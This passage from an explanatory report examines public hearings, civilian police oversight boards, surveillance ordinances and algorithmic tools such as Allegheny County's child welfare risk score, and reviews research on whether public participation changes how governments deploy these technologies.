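Menezes and Pozen (2025) propose a different remedy, drawing on research into deliberative democracy, in which people study and discuss an issue before giving a view. They want lawmakers to identify or create "coherent publics" with real power to legitimate a legal change. They do not test how well this works. A city could try it by choosing residents at random, paying them for their time and giving them access to the contract and to independent experts. That would fix much of the attendance problem,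 but the council would not have to follow the residents' recommendations.

In Amsterdam, benefit recipients took part in the consultation and were reasonably well informed, but the city continued with its welfare model after they told it to stop.

### What carries over to AI systems

Data center hearings are the closest match to the housing hearings that researchers have studied. They concern land, the burdens fall on neighbors, and most people who use the computing live elsewhere. In California, council agendas with more land use items also drew more speakers. Opponents are likely to be overrepresented at data center hearings too, though they may still be right about water or electricity.

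It is hard to predict from housing which side will be more eager to speak about police technology, because the gains and losses follow a different pattern. Plate readers record almost every driver, but the worst harms fall on a few people, such as a driver police stop by mistake or a woman an officer is stalking. Some of the benefits are concentrated too, since a shooting victim's family has a strong reason to want the cameras. Agendas with more public safety items drew no more speakers than agendas that focused on infrastructure, which suggests that organized campaigns did a lot to fill the meetings over Flock cameras.

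Many of the people most at risk will be missing whichever side turns out. A homeowner near a building site gets a letter about the hearing, but the drivers in a plate reader database don't. People also can't testify about a false match that hasn't happened yet.

Speaking at a hearing can be dangerous. Councils usually ask speakers to identify themselves, and many Boston-area towns also publish their addresses. These records made the attendance studies possible. An undocumented immigrant who testifies may be asked to state his name, on video, to the government whose data sharing he fears. Remote access does little to reduce this risk, but anonymous written comments and testimony from immigrant organizations can help. In these disputes, some people may be heard only through an advocacy group that sends the same speaker to every meeting, so officials should be careful about discounting frequent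 speakers.

Some people affected by an AI system have no formal say in the city that holds the hearings. A license plate reader records commuters from the next town, and an AI company's chatbot has users in many countries. More meetings in one city would not reach these people.

AI could also change who comments. Arsenault and Kreps (2026) point out in *Whose voice counts* that language models may help ordinary people understand a dense federal proposal and write a useful response. But organizations that already dominate the process may be better at using them. Models can also write a differently worded letter for every supporter of a campaign. Agencies that set aside form letters as spam, as New York's police did, will then find them much harder to spot.

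## What reviews of civilian oversight boards have found

A civilian oversight board meets all year, so its members can study a subject and follow up on promises in a way that people testifying at one hearing can't. Nearly 200 American cities have such a board for their police, according to Krishnamurthy's doctoral dissertation, *The Democratic Deficit in American Policing* (2023). Most of these boards deal with complaints about officers, not technology. But researchers have studied them for longer than they have studied privacy boards like San Diego's and Oakland's, and have tried to measure whether police behave differently once a board exists.

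### Three types of board

*Civilian Oversight*, an assessment by the Council on Criminal Justice, an American think tank, cites research that sorted 97 boards into three types. The table adds typical costs and powers from *Accountability* (2025), a draft chapter by the RIPA Board, a California state panel on racial profiling, and from *Models of Civilian Oversight of Law Enforcement*, a guide by NACOLE, the boards' national association.

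| Type | What it does | Share of the 97 | Cost and powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review | Checks the quality of investigations that police have finished | 40% | Cheapest. Mostly volunteers with limited authority |
| Investigation | Investigates complaints itself | 35% | Most expensive. Trained staff, more access to records, and the best chance of having subpoena power (the power to demand documents and testimony) |
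| Audit | Looks for patterns across many complaints and recommends new policies or training | 25% | In between. Needs expert staff, often with good access to records |

Oakland's and San Diego's privacy boards most resemble the review type, since their members are volunteers who assess documents that police wrote. New York's police inspector general is an auditor.

Few boards of any type can punish an officer. The Council on Criminal Justice reports that just six of the boards overseeing the 50 largest police agencies had some disciplinary authority. In Krishnamurthy's sample of large cities, 10.5 percent of boards did. The boards in that sample also answer mainly to politicians, who choose or approve the members in nearly 95 percent of cases.

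### Effects on arrests, killings and solved crimes

Ali and Pirog (2019), in *Social Accountability and Institutional Change*, surveyed oversight boards and compared racial gaps in disorderly conduct arrests, which depend heavily on an officer's judgment, and in police killings, which attract close scrutiny even without a board. They concluded that boards with wider authority were more likely to reduce the gaps. The RIPA Board breaks their results down by type.

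| Type | Racial gap in disorderly conduct arrests | Racial gap in police killings |
|---|---|---|
| Investigation | Smaller | Smaller |
| Audit | Smaller | No significant change |
| Review | Smaller for some boards | No significant change |

Boards of citizens appointed by municipal district had the largest effect, reducing the gap in disorderly conduct arrests by up to 41 percent. The RIPA Board counts this in favor of review boards, but the category is defined by how members are chosen and can include boards with other powers. The result may therefore reflect representation more than review.

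The result on killings is less certain. In an earlier conference version, *Social Accountability and Institutional Change*, Ali (2018) reported that police killed fewer white suspects in places with boards, but not fewer Black suspects, which would normally widen the racial gap. The published article may have used different data or a different measure, but the finding changed enough between versions to warrant caution.

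The Council on Criminal Justice also points out that the 2019 study did not account for other changes in policing over the same years. A city that creates a strong board may also be retraining its officers, and the training's effects could be mistaken for the board's. The same problem affects a later study of 217 cities from 1981 to 2015, which linked boards with broad authority to less violent crime and fewer killings of officers, and boards with narrow authority to more violent crime.

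Krishnamurthy dealt with this problem more directly, using data on 242 cities with more than 100,000 residents between 1980 and 2020. The method, called difference-in-differences, matches each city that created a board with up to 20 similar cities that had not, then compares how both changed:

effect of the board = change in the city that created one − average change in the matched cities

For example, if low-level arrests fell by 15 percent in both the city with a new board and the matched cities, the estimated effect is zero. The matching accounted for population, demographics, police budgets and the number of officers. The table shows the results for the five years after a city created its board.

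| Outcome | Result |
|---|---|
| Police killings | No detectable change, with estimates above zero in four of the five years |
| Police killings of Black residents | No detectable change |
| Low-level arrests | About 160 fewer per city each year, or 9%, which could easily be chance |
| Low-level arrests of Black residents | Nearly 120 fewer per 100,000 residents in the first year, then back to the old level |
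| Share of homicides solved | About 4 points higher in the first year, which could be chance, and no gain after that |

In *The Effect of Civilian Oversight on Police Organizational Performance*, Kim (2022) matched police departments that had civilian oversight with similar departments that didn't, and reached a similar conclusion. Arrests, crime, deadly force and killings of officers did not differ significantly. The only clear difference was in the share of crimes solved, which was 2.71 percentage points lower in departments with oversight. This may be because officers do less when they feel watched, or because cities are more likely to create boards where police are already performing badly.

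These null results don't prove that boards have no effect. In Krishnamurthy's sample, police killed an average of 1.39 people per city per year, so a modest improvement would be hard to detect. In a survey of 97 boards, nearly eight in ten were created after a local controversy over excessive force or racial bias, and police might have changed their behavior after such a controversy even without a board.

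Krishnamurthy attributes the results to the boards' lack of power but did not compare strong boards with weak ones, partly because their powers change over time. Ali and Pirog did compare them, with a weaker method. The findings would be consistent if most boards are too weak to have an effect and only a few strong ones have one, or if strong boards mainly appear in cities whose politicians already want to change the police. No study has yet distinguished between these explanations.

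The evidence on complaints is just as divided. One early national study found that departments with outside oversight were less likely to uphold complaints against officers, but a study of eight cities found that independent review raised the odds of a complaint being upheld by 78 percent.

### Budgets, advice and trust

Boards reduce racial gaps only when they have broad powers and the city keeps giving them staff and funding, according to *Studying Citizen Oversight of Police*, a summary of Ali's research by the School of Public Policy at UMBC, Ali's university.

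After Sacramento police officers shot and killed a man in a mental health crisis in 2016, a city council committee drafted a plan for a commission that could investigate complaints, with an independent investigator and a $600,000 budget. The council never received that plan. It voted unanimously instead for a Community Police Review Commission with no staff, no budget and only the power to advise. Councilmembers called it a first step.

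The Sacramento County Grand Jury's *Sacramento Community Police Review Commission* (2026) found that police had voluntarily carried out ten of the commission's 178 recommendations and the city council had voted to adopt one. Between 2018 and 2021, the council marked all 110 recommendations it received as "received and filed". Neither the police nor the council had to reply. The commission had no website of its own, and its meetings rarely drew more than five members of the public.

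The count may overstate the commission's failure, because some of the 178 recommendations may have been repeats or impractical. The grand jury criticized the lack of documentation standards for recommendations. But the people the grand jury interviewed from the police, the commission and the council all agreed that the commission could not work effectively. In 2021 the city auditor had asked for clearer roles, more resources and a way to track recommendations, and the council had still not acted on any of these requests.

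Sacramento is an extreme case of a common pattern. In a survey of oversight agencies, 78 percent said police leaders listen carefully to their recommendations, but only 46 percent said leaders frequently carry them out. Krishnamurthy cites a study of seven years of community meetings in Chicago, in which police did not respond to 74 percent of residents' comments.

A board's powers may also affect who gets involved. Krishnamurthy showed 1,537 Chicago residents different designs for a police board. They said they would be more willing to attend meetings and report complaints when the board could discipline officers and voters elected its members. The effect was largest in heavily policed neighborhoods. The real effect is probably smaller, because saying you would attend a meeting is much easier than going. Still, one explanation for Sacramento's empty seats may be that residents expect nothing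 to come of attending.

Supporters also hope that boards will increase public trust in the police. Schiff, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *Does civilian oversight impact police legitimacy?*, tested this with 2,503 American adults. Each read about an officer accused of misconduct and the police chief's decision. Some also learned whether a civilian board agreed.

On average, adding a board did not make people think the investigation was fairer. Trust in the chief did not rise significantly when the board agreed with the chief, and it fell by 0.35 to 0.41 points on a five-point scale when the board disagreed. Trust in the board also fell overall, though liberals trusted a board more when it found misconduct that the chief had denied.

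This gives police chiefs a reason to resist strong boards, but it is a poor argument against them, because a chief who wrongly clears an officer should lose some public trust. People who strongly disliked the police did consider an investigation fairer when it involved a board, and they are often the people such reforms are meant to reach.

### What surveillance ordinances have done

By 2021, 25 American jurisdictions had passed surveillance laws based on or similar to the CCOPS model. Only a handful also have an independent board that advises on the technology, so most of these councils review police proposals without outside help. No study has compared the use of surveillance in cities with and without these laws, as Krishnamurthy did for police boards. The best overall count is still Fidler's review of the first 14 jurisdictions, which found active oversight in 50 to 60 percent of them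 within an average of two and a half years.

| What had happened by September 2020 | Places |
|---|---|
| Approved purchases or use policies, required changes to policies, and completed annual reports | Santa Clara County, Oakland, Davis |
| Approved some purchases or policies and started annual reports | Seattle |
| Reports only | Cambridge, Berkeley, San Francisco |
| No sign of use | Somerville, Lawrence, Yellow Springs, Palo Alto |
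| Too new to judge, or impossible to verify | Madison, New York City, Nashville |

The count measures activity rather than influence. It is also six years old, and it could not show how these laws would work once police started asking for more controversial tools.

Eight of the 14 laws gave residents some right to sue. Fewer than half regulated the secrecy agreements that technology companies often ask police to sign. Oakland, Lawrence and Yellow Springs banned these agreements, while Seattle and Berkeley required the city to publish them. Fidler considered the lack of such rules in the other laws the biggest weakness, because city councils can regulate their own contracts more easily than judges can.

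Thorough review can be slow. Seattle's report on police plate readers is 353 pages long, and a department needs months of staff time to write a report of that length, which volunteers then need many hours to read. Reviewing San Diego's 300 or so existing technologies to a similar standard would have taken decades.

Cities have often broken their own rules requiring departments to hand over information, and a board without staff is unlikely to notice what is missing. Detroit's police missed the deadline for posting a report on their gunshot detectors. In Oakland, the privacy group Secure Justice sued in 2021, contending that the police and the city attorney's office had not given the privacy commission documents it had requested, according to Pandey and Saxena.

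Governments can also weaken oversight laws. The Council on Criminal Justice found that even police oversight boards that began with independence, money and access to records usually fell short later. The reasons included shrinking budgets, fading political support and amendments to the laws that created them. San Diego's council exempted several kinds of technology from review less than two years after passing its ordinance.

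San Francisco's 2019 ordinance required the Board of Supervisors to approve a surveillance technology before police used it. In March 2024, voters passed Proposition E, which lets police use a new technology for up to a year before submitting a policy for it. Surveillance ordinances exist to guarantee approval before use, and Proposition E reverses that order. By the time the supervisors consider the policy, police will have cases to cite and officers who rely on the tool, and rejecting the policy would mean taking the tool away.

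The vote on Proposition E also suggests that people who testify about police technology may be more opposed to it than voters are. It is imperfect evidence, because the measure also loosened rules on car chases and reduced officers' paperwork. But supporters can fairly argue that the whole electorate had more right to decide than the few dozen people at a typical hearing.

Some opponents of police surveillance also distrust the ordinances, arguing that a public process makes surveillance look legitimate without stopping it. They would rather take the tools away altogether. Other opponents see the laws as a useful step because they make police disclose which tools they have.

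### The legibility trap

Pandey and Saxena have developed the first of these arguments into a general theory. They argue that agencies keep consulting people and then deploying much the same systems because of how the agencies record what people say. They call this the legibility trap, taking the word "legibility" from the political scientist James Scott, who argued that states simplify society into categories they can administer.

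According to the theory, the trap appears when three conditions hold together:

1. An agency can account only for what it has written down.
2. It fixes the categories for recording participation before anyone takes part, for example in a procurement document or a report template.
3. The demands that would limit the agency most, such as a demand not to deploy the system at all, don't fit those categories.

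A comment that a database needs better security is recorded and leads to a fix, but a comment that the government should not be scoring families at all either fits no category or becomes one of many preferences for officials to weigh. The agency can then truthfully report that it consulted the community. Pandey and Saxena argue that better facilitators and more detailed records won't help, because the categories were set before the first meeting.

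Pandey and Saxena also describe a harm to the people who take part. They think that being asked to speak repeatedly, without getting a real answer, weakens people's sense that they can act politically. Tawana Petty, who spent years organizing against facial recognition in Detroit, said she was "beyond exhausted".

### Allegheny County's six meetings

Their clearest example is the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which the county that includes Pittsburgh has used since August 2016. When someone calls the child welfare hotline to report possible abuse or neglect, the tool uses government data to calculate a risk score for the family. Staff consider the score when deciding whether to investigate.

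The county consulted people voluntarily. It also paid for an ethics review and outside evaluations, which is more than most governments do. In its FAQ, the county calls community engagement "a priority" and mentions six meetings about the project, including three early ones to gather feedback from "key external stakeholders".

An evaluation of the process lists caseworkers, supervisors, agency leaders, service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a family court judge among the participants. Pandey and Saxena found no official document that named families in the child welfare system as participants. The evaluation records a question about whether the tool would collect new data on families. Presenters answered that it used only data the county already had.

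Researchers who spoke with affected families heard a more basic objection, that the tool treats poverty as a sign of bad parenting. Pandey and Saxena found no evidence that the county had recorded, answered or rejected it. The ethics review focused mainly on accuracy and found it "hard to conceive of an ethical argument" against using the most accurate instrument available. That reasoning is sound for choosing between two ways of screening the same calls, but it doesn't settle whether poverty should count toward the score.

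The omission mattered because the tool's effects were unequal. An independent analysis found that the algorithm alone would have produced a 20 percent gap between the rates at which Black and white children were selected for investigation. Staff who used their own judgment alongside the score reduced the gap to 9 percent. The county's later evaluation examined such gaps, but the tool was already in use.

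### How well the theory holds up

Pandey and Saxena examined 22 documents, eight from Allegheny, seven from Detroit and seven from Oakland. They coded each one for who speaks, how it describes what the community said, and what it leaves out. Both read every document and discussed their disagreements, but they did not report how often they agreed. Other readers might well have coded some passages differently, particularly because deciding that something is missing requires a view of what should have been there.

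The documents also can't show everything that happened. If no record names a family at Allegheny's meetings, families may have been absent, or they may have attended without anyone writing it down. Either would be a failure by the county, the first in deciding whom to invite and the second in keeping records.

The Detroit example has more serious problems. Pandey and Saxena argue that the city's record turned Petty's criticism into a mere preference, but they analyze a radio station's report on the 2020 council vote. A short news story leaves out most of a long meeting, so it can't show what the council's own record kept. They also write that police signed the facial recognition contract without council approval, but the council approved it in July 2017. In arguing that participation changed nothing, they focus on the 2020 vote and the 2021 ordinance and pass over the 2019 hearings, which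 led to stricter rules.

Agencies in other places did record demands not to deploy. Amsterdam's project summary includes the Participation Council's objections to Smart Check. Oakland's privacy commission voted against the Flock contract, and San Diego's privacy board advised the city council to reject police cameras. Officials understood these refusals but went ahead anyway, and the groups had no power to stop them.

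New York's police fit the theory better, since they set aside most public comments on their draft policies as potential spam. Sacramento's council similarly marked recommendations "received and filed". Officials in both places could then finish the process without responding to the comments or recommendations they had labelled this way.

Refusal has also succeeded against facial recognition in Milwaukee and, at the city council, against Tucson's data center. Pandey and Saxena would probably reply that neither case contradicts them, since Milwaukee's commission could threaten a binding order and Tucson's council controlled the water. They say that a single example of well-designed participation that held a deployed public system to account, without outside legal authority, would prove them wrong. That condition makes their theory hard to disprove, because almost any success will involve someone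 with some legal power.

The most useful part of the theory is its explanation of how Oakland partly escaped the trap. Pandey and Saxena credit four features of the city's law: the power to refuse exists before any particular consultation, a body outside the police reviews proposals, the city has to justify the technology, and police must report every year. San Diego's ordinance has all four, yet police there used plate readers for years against the advice of the city's board. Pandey and Saxena accept that these features are not enough. The evidence on police boards suggests that they also need staff and money.

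They also recommend that agencies publish demands that a system not be deployed, along with testimony that disagrees with the official view. This would be cheap and would have helped in New York, where nobody outside the police could read the comments. But Amsterdam's case showed that an agency can accurately record a refusal and still ignore it.

### Three California cities and one camera company

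The disputes over Flock's license plate readers in 2026 offer a rough test of whether surveillance ordinances change decisions. Santa Cruz and Mountain View ended their Flock contracts, while San Jose kept its contract but tightened the rules. All three cities are in the same part of California, are subject to the same state law on plate reader data, and faced the same national controversy.

None of them is among the 14 places with surveillance laws that Fidler listed in 2020. Santa Clara County, which contains Mountain View and San Jose, was on the list, but its ordinance covers county agencies and not city police. San Jose does have an older kind of oversight, an independent police auditor. According to the RIPA Board, the city council created the office in 1993 to review complaint investigations and recommend policy changes. San Jose still kept the cameras, though an office that mainly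 deals with complaints may have had little to do with that decision.

Cities that do have ordinances were just as divided.

| City | On Fidler's 2020 list, or passed an ordinance later | What happened to the Flock cameras or contract |
|---|---|---|
| Santa Cruz | No ordinance on the 2020 list | Ended the contract |
| Mountain View | No ordinance on the 2020 list | Ended the contract |
| San Jose | No ordinance on the 2020 list | Kept the contract under tighter rules |
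| San Diego | Yes, passed in 2022 | Kept the cameras in 2025 and shut them off in 2026 |
| Oakland | Yes | Approved a new contract with conditions in 2025, which was still unsigned in August 2026 |
| Berkeley | Yes | Postponed a vote on a larger Flock system |

If ordinances strongly influenced whether a city kept its cameras, the two groups should differ, and they don't. Six cities are too few to rule out a smaller effect, and they weren't chosen at random. Cities that pass surveillance laws may also have more residents who worry about surveillance, which would make the laws look more effective than they are.

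What police and companies did probably mattered more. Mountain View's police chief had already lost confidence in Flock, and San Diego's council had a majority against the cameras before its annual review. Larger cities may also find it harder to give up plate readers because more investigations depend on them. This could help explain San Jose's choice, although San Diego is larger.

An ordinance may make more difference after a city drops a vendor. A city that only cancels a contract can often switch to another company's cameras, as Fresno's council did when it approved a contract for Axon plate readers to replace Flock's. San Diego's council withdrew permission to use the technology itself, so police will have to go back through the public process before using plate readers from any company.
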